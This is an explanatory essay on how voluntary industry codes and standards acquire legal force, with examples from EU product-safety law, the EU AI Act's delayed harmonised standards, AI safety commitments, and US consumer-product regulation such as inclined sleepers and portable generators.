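# How voluntary codes become law, and what that does to safety commitments

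## What is a voluntary code, and how does it gain legal force?

A voluntary code is a written set of practices that firms may choose to follow. An industry association, a regulator or a group of outside experts may draft it. A firm becomes a signatory by formally declaring that it will follow the code. Codes exist for cigarette advertising, chemical plants, debit cards and, since 2023, the most capable AI models. No law requires a firm to sign, but many codes later acquire legal consequences. This process, called hardening, can turn a sentence on a company's website into a duty that a court will enforce.

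Industry Canada (1998), then a department of the Canadian government, defined voluntary codes as "non-legislatively required commitments" that companies and other organisations make to influence or control behaviour. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which bans unfair commercial practices, defines them more narrowly as rules "not imposed by law, regulation or administrative provision" that traders undertake to follow.

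Three other kinds of document resemble voluntary codes. A technical standard sets requirements for a product or process, with ways of testing them, and a standards body usually adopts it by consensus. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law; firms do not sign it, and it creates no new duty. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether they agreed or not. These categories can overlap. Industry Canada's *Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (1996) counted a bicycle-helmet standard among voluntary codes. Engineers use "code" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a legal requirement that has no signatories. Georgian College's library guide, *Standards and codes*, defines a code as a standard that authorities have enacted into law, like a building code.

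In AI, the best-known example is the commitments the White House secured from leading developers in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups them with a Canadian code for advanced generative systems and pledges from international AI summits. None of these is legally binding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that AI labs design their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally. It adds, however, that the labs have built more safety infrastructure than any law required.

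### Why firms write codes and governments accept them

Firms usually write voluntary codes in response to a threat, whether from a new law, a competitor or a boycott, which is why Industry Canada called the word "voluntary" something of a misnomer. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed a series of disasters that had raised the prospect of tighter regulation. Fear of European boycotts largely drove Canada's forestry certification scheme. Sometimes the pressure comes from rivals. Australian fruit juice makers, for example, prepared a purity code that let any of them have a competitor's juice tested at an independent laboratory.

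Governments have their own reasons to favour voluntary codes. A code costs the state less than a regulation, takes less time to write, and can be amended without going back to a legislature. Industry Canada's summary of a 1996 symposium attributed official interest in codes to government cutbacks as well as the limits of conventional regulation. Codes can also apply where a country's laws do not. The clothing chain Gap, for example, wrote labour standards into its contracts with suppliers abroad, covering factories that no law of its home country governed.

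Firms also know more than officials do about a new technology, which is an argument for letting them draft the code. And a code may be all that a government can get when it can't pass a statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the White House negotiated the 2023 AI commitments with company executives without authorisation from the legislature.

Industry Canada lists several conditions in which codes tend to work, including a mature, stable industry, comparatively few players of similar size, and a credible threat of legal action. Frontier AI has few players, but it is hardly mature or stable. Industry Canada also warned that codes alone may not be enough where non-compliance has serious consequences, such as a risk to health or safety, and that breaking a code can bring regulatory or civil liability. The extent of that liability, and who has to prove what, depend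 on how the code gains legal force.

### Six routes to legal force

A voluntary code can gain legal force through six main routes, ordered here roughly from least to most binding on the firm. A more binding route doesn't necessarily improve safety, since a statute can strictly enforce a policy that requires nothing of substance.

A hypothetical AI developer, Larkfield, illustrates the differences. It has signed a code promising that an outside team will test its model for four weeks before every major release. The test costs $1 million. Larkfield now wants to release after one week, which would save $750,000 and put the model on sale three weeks sooner. Its rival, Brackwater, never signed the code and routinely tests for one week.

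### 1. A regulator punishes the broken promise as deception

If a firm advertises that it follows a code and then breaks it, a consumer regulator can treat the claim as deceptive, but it has to prove the deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a representation or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and that it is "material", meaning likely to affect what that consumer does or buys. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* quotes this test from the FTC's policy statement.

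In Europe, enforcement also depends on how the commitment is worded. Under the European Union's directive, the commitment must be verifiable and firm rather than aspirational, and the trader must have indicated that the code binds it. Part 4 of the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers only requirements that leave the trader no discretion and that someone can verify. A promise to "strive for" safety would probably fail both tests, which gives traders a reason to word their commitments vaguely.

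Google's $22.5 million penalty in 2012 is a good, though indirect, example. The FTC charged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with a certain advertising cookie, had cited its membership of an industry group with a self-regulatory code, and had then placed the cookie anyway. But the penalty was for breaching an October 2011 settlement with the agency over an earlier product, and Google admitted no liability. The privacy promise led to a fine because that settlement had already put Google under an order. In 2026 the European Union adopted a comparable mechanism for AI, allowing its AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to make commitments binding during an investigation into the systems it supervises.

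Larkfield's main risk therefore comes from testing for one week while its website still advertises the code. If it publicly withdraws from the code first, it breaks no promise with its next release, and the harm is mostly to its reputation.

### 2. Following the code counts as evidence of compliance

In some cases a statute already imposes a duty, often in general words, and the code offers one accepted way for a firm to show that it has met it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) is one example. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance". A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Either way, the firm must show that it complies, and the regulator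 judges this on the facts.

Similarly, a claimant in a negligence suit can cite an industry code as evidence of what a careful firm does, even if the firm being sued never signed it.

Larkfield may leave such a code and keep its $750,000, but it will then have to spend some of that money on evidence that one week of testing controls the same risks. The statute applies to Larkfield whether or not it follows the code, so if the regulator isn't persuaded by the evidence, Larkfield faces penalties for breaching the statute.

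### 3. Following it creates a presumption of conformity or a safe harbour

Under a presumption of conformity, authorities treat a firm that meets a recognised standard as having met the matching legal requirement, unless someone shows otherwise. In the EU, the presumption applies to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The firm must still comply with the law, but an authority that doubts its product has to show where it falls short, as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains. Article 55(2) of the AI Act reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, so the EU's AI code does not carry it. Commentators often say that it does, as in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025.

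A safe harbour goes further by shielding a firm from some or all liability if it follows a stated practice or an approved programme. The firm must prove that it did so, but then it doesn't have to show separately that it complied with the underlying law on the points the safe harbour covers. US rules on children's online privacy give this kind of protection to websites that follow a programme the FTC has approved.

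A manufacturer that departs from a recognised standard can lose more than the presumption. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the official specifications that can replace them, covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If a rule like this applied to Larkfield, and the standard contained the four-week test, departing from that test would mean paying an outside assessor and waiting for one to become available. The wait could easily use up the three weeks saved.

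### 4. A statute holds the firm to its own published policy

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. To prove a breach under a law of this type, the authority compares the firm's policy with its conduct. It does not have to show that any customer read the policy or relied on it. The firm cannot opt out of the duty, but it can rewrite the policy within any limits the statute sets. If Larkfield's policy promised four weeks of testing, the firm would break the law by testing for only one, but it would face much less legal risk if the policy promised to test for "an appropriate period".

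A milder approach is "comply or explain", a rule that lets a firm depart from a code if it publishes its reasons. Stock-market rules on how companies run their boards often take this form. The firm has to show only that it gave an explanation, so Larkfield could run its one-week test if it included a paragraph of explanation in its annual report. It would then face only its investors' reaction to that explanation.

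### 5. A law copies or cites the code's text

In 1996 Industry Canada listed the Canadian Standards Association's Model Privacy Code as a voluntary standard. Four years later Parliament set out the code's principles in a schedule to the federal privacy act for private businesses. Once a code becomes part of a statute, a firm that breaks the statute is liable whether or not it signed the code. It can avoid these obligations only by leaving the market or persuading legislators to change the law.

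A law can adopt the code as it stood on a certain date or as its drafters may later revise it. A fixed version becomes outdated unless the legislature updates it. Including future revisions keeps the law current but lets a private body change it. Under either approach, both Brackwater and Larkfield must complete the four-week test and pay its $1 million fee.

### 6. The state extends the code to firms that never signed

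Germany can declare a wage agreement between employers and unions binding on a whole sector, so that firms outside the agreement cannot undercut the firms inside it. An authority then has to show that the agreement covers the firm and that the firm broke it. A firm that never consented cannot use that as a defence, and can only challenge the decision to extend the agreement to the whole sector.

For Brackwater, extension has much the same result as copying the code into a statute, and it is debatable which is more drastic. Extension goes further in one respect, because it binds outsiders to a text that no legislature has adopted and that their competitors may have written. Industry Canada's warning that firms can use a code as cover for collusion applies most strongly to extension.

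The EU AI Act once seemed to contain such a power. Its original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the Union. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued that this could work like the German mechanism, but accepted that a narrower reading was defensible. The EU has since replaced that paragraph with one that has the Commission assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, but doesn't let it grant general validity. The regulation that made this change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

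### Floors, freezing and the firms that stay outside

The safety floor is the lowest level of safety practice among the firms in a market. Larkfield is at four weeks and Brackwater is at one, so the floor is one week. If ten more firms sign the code, average practice improves, but the floor stays at one week because Brackwater carries on as before.

Brackwater is also free-riding, which means it benefits from the code without the burden of complying. If the code reassures the public and keeps regulators away, Brackwater benefits too. Industry Canada thought that free-riding gave consumers a false sense of security and penalised the firms that conformed. *Voluntary Approaches, the Environment and the Law*, a Canadian legal study, lists typical weaknesses of codes, including the difficulty of applying rules to free riders and a lower likelihood of rigorous standards. Of the six routes, only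 copying the code into law or extending it would reliably bring Brackwater up to four weeks.

Adverse selection is the tendency of a weakly policed code to attract the firms that most need the reputation it offers. If nobody checks whether signatories comply, a firm with a poor record gains the most from signing, and a careful firm gains little from signing alongside it. The members can end up with worse records than the industry as a whole.

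Freezing means holding practice at the level written into a code after better practice has become possible or necessary. Suppose that more capable models come to need eight weeks of testing. Larkfield has met the code by testing for four weeks and has no legal reason to do more. It may even have a reason not to promise more. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that firms lose the incentive to exceed the minimum if regulators enforce voluntary extras as strictly as legal duties. Industry Canada warned that codes can also block or delay laws that the public needs, and recommended that codes include a commitment to regular review, to help "raise the bar". Drafters can easily revise a code while they still control the text, but once a legislature has copied it into a statute, moving from four weeks to eight takes another act of the legislature.

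## How does a presumption of conformity work in European product safety law?

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical specifications for each product into its own legislation. Ministers struggled to agree on these texts, and the details quickly became outdated. Under the "New Approach", adopted in 1985, legislators set only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve to protect health and safety, and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on a 2016 judgment, describes these bodies as private organisations of experts and business representatives.

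Harmonized rules were meant to promote trade as much as safety. Member states already had to accept most goods that were lawfully on sale elsewhere in the Community. But they could still block goods on public-interest grounds, as *Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards* explains, and each country's standards body could issue its own specifications. With one set of requirements and one set of standards, a manufacturer could sell the same design throughout the Community.

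A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, kept that division of labour and gave lawmakers a common set of assessment procedures to choose from when writing product laws. Only CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications) may write harmonised standards. The European Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard creates no presumption of conformity until that citation appears.

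### From legal requirement to CE mark

Suppose a small firm makes bread slicers for bakeries. The EU's Machinery Regulation lists the essential requirements for machines in its Annex III, as a 2025 notice by the Product Compliance Institute explains. One of them is that the design must prevent dangerous contact with moving parts or, where a risk remains, include guards. The regulation doesn't give measurements for a bread slicer, so a harmonised standard supplies them. It might allow an 8-millimetre gap in the guard only if the blade sits at least 120 millimetres behind it, and require the blade to stop within two seconds of someone opening the cover. (These figures are illustrative.)

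The firm starts by listing the slicer's hazards and checking which of them the standard covers. It then designs and tests the machine and collects the drawings, calculations and test results in a technical file. The firm may assess most machines itself, but for some riskier types it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine meets EU law, and nobody in government has approved the slicer at this point.

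Market surveillance authorities usually get involved once goods are on sale. They inspect the goods, test samples and ask for technical files. They can order a manufacturer to fix a machine, stop selling it or recall it.

Some consumer goods are covered only by a general safety requirement, not a detailed law. The Commission first has to decide what a standard for these goods should achieve. It did so for gymnastic equipment in a 2011 decision and then asked for standards to match it, according to the legal text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

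### What the presumption changes

The firm could legally ignore the standard and protect bakers with a light sensor that stops the blade. But it would have to show, with its own tests and reasoning, that the sensor achieves what the regulation demands, and an inspector would have to judge an unfamiliar design. If the firm uses the standard guard, it only has to show that it followed the standard. An authority that still thinks the slicer is dangerous then has to explain why.

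The presumption covers only what the standard covers. An annex to each harmonised standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which provisions of the law. If the slicer standard covers blades but not noise, the firm must deal with noise separately. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* warns that vague matching weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation. The Commission's review checklist therefore covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.

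An authority may find that the slicer doesn't meet the standard, perhaps because the gap in the guard measures 11 millimetres, in which case the presumption never applied. A harder case is a machine that matches the standard in every detail but still injures people because the committee overlooked how bakers clean the blade. The authority can restrict that machine despite the presumption, but if the slicer is also on sale in other member states, it must notify them and the Commission. If the Commission concludes that the standard is at fault, the dispute is then about the standard itself.

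A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection to a cited standard without waiting for an injury. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal removes the presumption but doesn't outlaw products built to the standard, since manufacturers can still try to prove directly that those products meet the legal requirements.

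The Commission can itself object to a standard by refusing to cite it, but it can't rewrite the standard. It told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law, and that it has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that.

### How voluntary are the standards?

Few slicer makers would choose to produce their own evidence when a standard is available, and a small firm may be unable to afford it. Customers may also refuse to buy a slicer that doesn't follow the standard. In three judgments, the EU's Court of Justice has worked out some of the legal consequences of private standards having this much influence.

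The earliest, *Fra.bo* (2012), concerned an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. DVGW, a private German association, certified fittings for water systems against its own standard, W 534. According to a written question in the European Parliament (2007), W 534 went beyond the corresponding European standard and included a durability test that the European one lacked. When DVGW withdrew Fra.bo's certificate, Fra.bo argued that this breached the EU's rules on the free movement of goods. DVGW replied that those rules bound states, not private associations.

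German law treated certified fittings as compliant. Manufacturers could in theory prove compliance without a certificate, but the Court found this option of little or no practical use because it was difficult and costly, and virtually all customers bought certified fittings. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) recounts that the Court concluded DVGW in reality "holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market". The free-movement rules therefore applied to DVGW's standard-setting and certification.

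The legal scholar Harm Schepel argued that *Fra.bo*, together with a 2012 regulation on standardisation, opened harmonised standards to challenge by any "disgruntled manufacturer" whose products they excluded. That inference from the case is contestable because W 534 was a national standard and DVGW had unusually strong control over its market.

*James Elliott* (2016) arose from serious cracks that appeared in a youth facility in Ireland after a contractor had built it. According to Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014), the Irish High Court accepted that fill material from the supplier, Irish Asphalt, had caused the cracks by expanding with moisture, a phenomenon called pyrite heave. The supply contract required material that met an Irish standard, which implemented a harmonised European one, as the RENFORCE Blog (2017) explains. The Irish Supreme Court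 asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard, and how the European presumption of conformity affected a buyer's rights under Irish sales law.

The Court held that the harmonised standard formed part of EU law, so it could interpret the standard. But according to EU Law Radar's summary, national law alone governed whether the standard supplied an implied term of a private contract. The presumption therefore helps the maker of bread slicers against a regulator but doesn't settle a claim by a bakery that bought a defective machine.

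The judgment also put more weight on the Commission's supervision of standards bodies, which the Court expected to be detailed. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had since revised its template for requests and written guidance for officials on checking standards before citation. It also moved the citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

People have to buy harmonised standards, which is odd if the standards are part of EU law. Standards bodies own the copyright and fund themselves partly through sales. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, holding that the standards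 formed part of EU law because of their legal effects and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Some lawyers still read *James Elliott* narrowly. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the Court called standards "part of Union law" only to establish its jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. That reading seems hard to reconcile with *Public.Resource.Org*, a case about access to documents decided four months before the opinion, in which the Court relied on the same idea.

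The Commission maintains that the right of access covers standards only after citation, and doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The European Ombudsman (2026), Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April letter that the Court hadn't decided whether the public could see meeting records or lists of participants, so citizens may not be able to find out who argued for a standard they can ask to read.

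### Who sits on the committees

That last problem matters more for AI than for bread slicers, because AI standards can affect fundamental rights as well as physical safety. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the EU AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is one of four bodies that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in standard-setting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen.

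Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission disagreed, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also argued that industry had to be central because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the standards' main users.

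The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's membership list leaves out professional affiliations. An "independent" could be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A head count also doesn't measure influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and large companies can more easily pay someone to attend years of meetings. The Commission's average annual grants to the four representative bodies range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and these cover all fields of standardisation, not just AI. However, Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk and quality management, so smaller interests do have an active role.

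In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more open.

### What happens when a standard changes

Standards bodies revise their standards as technology and accident records change, but the presumption applies to the version the Commission has cited. If a committee publishes a better slicer standard in March and the Commission cites it in November, the older version keeps its legal effect in the meantime. A manufacturer that adopts the new version before then may have to show separately that its slicers meet the law.

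When the Commission cites the new version, it usually sets a later date for withdrawing the old one, so that manufacturers can use either until then. Slicers that the firm sold before that date remain lawful, but it can't rely on the old standard for any it places on the market afterwards, even identical ones already in its warehouse. The firm must redesign those or prove by other means that they meet the essential requirements.

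This protects firms from having to rebuild every machine already in use, but it leaves older designs in bakeries for decades. Ageing is a different problem for AI, where providers update models frequently and testing methods are still immature. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* points out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and that its behaviour can shift as the data around it changes. A single test at launch may be enough for a blade guard, but not for an AI model. The paper also argues that a general AI standard can't set meaningful error thresholds for every sector. A tolerable error rate in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

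### The AI Act's late standards

The AI Act applies the New Approach to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are products that EU law already regulates, or safety components of those products. The act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, among other things. Most of these duties describe outcomes or processes, so providers were counting on standards for specific instructions.

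The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. Their committee missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. It also ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, because it concluded that the standard rested on a different understanding of risk from the AI Act's.

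In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the development of standards. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee can skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. The Commission may therefore cite a text with known faults, and providers would get their presumption of conformity from that text while the committee worked on its replacement.

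The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was more than three years after the original request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but that overstates its scope. It mainly supports Article 17 of the act, which covers how a provider organises its quality controls. Meeting it doesn't show that a hiring system is accurate or that its training data are sound.

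By the time of that citation, the EU had moved the deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the change, alongside slow preparations by national authorities. The Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators split them from a wider package on digital law so that they would take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

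The duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments did not change the act's core obligations.

Machines are treated separately, so if the bread slicer used an AI camera to detect hands near the blade, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, according to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

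The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs their developers to the EU's code of practice instead.

### Should a late standard delay the law?

The AI Omnibus gives critics of this system a good example. Elected legislators postponed the date they had set for protecting people from high-risk AI after a committee of private bodies missed its deadlines for writing standards. Some of the experts on that committee work for companies that the law will regulate. Even if nobody stalls on purpose, a company that would rather comply later has less reason to help the committee finish if late standards delay its legal duties.

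Under the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk duties would have started a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the member states rejected that trigger and chose fixed dates, which ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) sums up as "no ifs or buts". If the standards are late again, the duties will still start on those dates unless legislators amend the act again.

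Defenders of the delay reply that companies can't comply without standards, because each provider has to invent its own proof of compliance and each assessor has to judge evidence that it can't easily compare with anyone else's. This makes compliance harder but not impossible, since standards are voluntary and a provider may always prove compliance another way. The AI Omnibus itself refers only to a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

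In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, instead of harmonised standards to assess an AI system that reads facial emotions for an interactive art installation. The first version of the model had too little data on race and age to judge whether it was fair. The team found better data, retrained the model and documented the changes. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The team nevertheless concluded that no such catalogue could replace harmonised standards for legal compliance. They assessed only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so the exercise fell short of a full test of the AI Act. Still, it suggests that a provider can do much of the safety work without a standard, but without assurance that a regulator will accept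 the result.

That assurance matters a lot to small companies, and also to outside assessors, who need standards to assess against. The need for it is a weaker reason to excuse a large provider from managing its risks at all until December 2027. The EU could, for example, have started the duties on time and limited penalties while standards were missing.

Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

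Legislators don't always postpone a law when its standards are late. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, also depends on harmonised standards. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed giving the drafters two more months by amending its request to the standards bodies, leaving the dates in the act unchanged. The first of those standards appeared on 18 November. A two-month delay is much easier to absorb than the AI committee's, so the comparison shows only that legislators can choose whether to postpone the law.

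The new AI dates leave less time to apply the standards than they seem to. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft standard when it went out for enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), has a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, providers of hiring or education systems will have less than eight months to apply it before their duties begin.

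## What happened when US safety regulators relied on industry standards and pledges?

In the United States, a voluntary standard can keep the government from making a rule, whereas in Europe, following a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with an existing law. Congress gave voluntary standards this effect in 1981, when it amended the statute governing the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees most household goods. The separate agency that regulates cars has no duty to defer to industry, but in 2016 it chose to rely on a pledge by carmakers.

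### The duty to defer

Federal law requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if compliance with the voluntary standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and "substantial compliance" is likely. The statute doesn't set a percentage for either test.

Suppose space heaters cause 1,000 burns a year. A voluntary standard would prevent 800 of them if every heater met it, and nine in ten heaters do, so it prevents roughly 720. A federal rule might prevent 950. If the Commission finds that the voluntary standard reduces the risk adequately and that nine in ten is substantial compliance, it can't adopt the federal rule, even though the rule would prevent another 230 burns. (These figures are illustrative.)

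Industry can use this duty to stop a rule that is already under way. When the Commission starts work on a rule, it invites people to submit standards that might deal with the hazard. If one of those standards passes both tests, the Commission must end the proceeding. The argument for this arrangement is that it lets a small agency spend its time on hazards that industry has neglected.

Formal reliance gives a voluntary standard some legal force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm must tell the Commission if its product fails a voluntary standard the Commission has relied on. This duty applies only if the Commission ended a rulemaking, or withdrew a rule, after explicitly finding that the standard passed both tests. If the Commission never opened a rulemaking, the firm doesn't have this particular duty.

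The Commission also has less power over a product that falls short of a voluntary standard than over one that breaks a federal rule, which is illegal to sell. To force a recall of a product that only falls short of a voluntary standard, the Commission generally has to hold a hearing, and the firm can then challenge the order in court. The Commission therefore usually tries to negotiate a recall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

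The test of substantial compliance is hard to apply because few people collect the necessary data. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2012 that no one routinely tracked compliance with voluntary standards, though industry participants generally considered compliance high. Firms have reasons to comply, since some retailers demand proof and an injured customer may sue. But much of the evidence about compliance comes from firms that would rather not have a federal rule.

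### When the industry's standard becomes the law

For cots, high chairs and other durable products for infants and toddlers, Congress took nearly the opposite approach. Section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the Commission to examine the voluntary standards for these products and issue mandatory ones. The mandatory standards must be "substantially the same" as the voluntary ones, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. Section 104 is also known as the *Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act*, after a toddler who died when a portable crib collapsed.

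Later revisions can become law with very little work by the Commission. Under a procedure Congress added in 2011, a revision becomes mandatory 180 days after the standards body notifies the Commission of it, unless the Commission decides within the first 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety.

Section 104 raises the minimum level of safety, because manufacturers that ignored the voluntary standard must now meet it or leave the market. The automatic updates reduce the risk that the law will stay tied to an outdated standard. But the industry committee still writes the first draft of the law, and its mistakes can become legal requirements.

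### Inclined sleepers

That nearly happened with inclined sleepers, padded seats in which a baby sleeps at an angle of up to 30 degrees. Fisher-Price introduced the best-known model, the Rock 'n Play, in 2009. Paediatricians advise putting babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. On a slope, a baby's head can fall forward and block the airway, and a baby who rolls over may be unable to lift its face out of the padding.

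The Commission was developing a mandatory standard for bassinets at the time, and a steeply sloping sleeper could not have met it. Inclined sleepers instead became a separate category. In 2015, ASTM International, the private body that writes most American standards for children's products, published a standard for sleepers with slopes of between 10 and 30 degrees. It addressed hazards such as tipping over and structural failure but allowed the slope itself.

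In April 2017 the Commission proposed to make a version of this standard mandatory under section 104. By then it knew of 14 deaths in inclined sleepers. Two years later, before the Commission had finished the rule, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays after reports of more than 30 deaths. Kids II recalled about 694,000 sleepers two weeks after that, following reports of five deaths. By late 2019 the Commission had counted 73 deaths in inclined sleepers since 2005.

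A death in a sleeper doesn't prove that the slope caused it, but researchers working for the Commission tested how babies moved and breathed on inclined products and concluded that none of the designs they examined was safe for sleep. The Commission dropped its 2017 proposal and in June 2021 adopted a rule, effective June 2022, limiting the slope of infant sleep products to 10 degrees. Congress banned steeper sleepers in May 2022, and the U.S. Code (2022) now lists them as "banned hazardous products", along with padded crib bumpers.

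The voluntary standard did little about the most important hazard. It may even have done harm by giving a dangerous design its own recognised category, and the eventual law rejected the standard's central assumption. The standard probably also delayed that law, because the Commission spent years preparing to adopt it when it could have applied limits like those for bassinets. The industry committee wasn't solely responsible, since the Commission had agreed to treat the sleepers separately and section 104 already allowed it to set a stricter limit.

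### Two standards for portable generators

Industry produced two standards for portable generators, and the Commission had to consider both. A generator's engine gives off carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can quickly kill people who run one in a garage or basement during a power cut. The Commission attributes roughly 80 American deaths a year to carbon monoxide from generators. It opened a rulemaking in 2006 and proposed limits on the engines' emissions in November 2016.

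Two voluntary standards followed in 2018. The safety organisation UL wrote one, UL 2201, which limits how much carbon monoxide a generator may emit and requires it to shut off when the gas builds up around it. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association wrote the other, G300, which requires only the shutoff. G300 also lets the gas reach 800 parts per million before an immediate shutoff, compared with 400 under UL 2201.

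In 2022 the Commission's staff published estimates, based on simulations of 511 past deaths, that nearly all of those people would have survived if the generators had met UL 2201. Meeting G300 would have saved about 87% of them, leaving around 69 deaths.

Few manufacturers built generators to UL 2201, since its emission limit requires changes to the engine. G300, the industry's own standard, was more popular because a manufacturer could add a sensor and a shutoff to an existing design. Staff concluded that neither standard had substantial compliance. UL 2201 would have dealt with the hazard if manufacturers had used it, while G300 had a better chance of wide use but would not have prevented about one death in eight.

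Manufacturers could fairly reply that a shutoff on sale now saves more people than a cleaner engine that isn't available yet. Under G300, they introduced a safety feature that no federal rule required. But the timing suggests that the Commission's 2016 proposal prompted them to act, so G300 is weak evidence of what they would have done without regulatory pressure.

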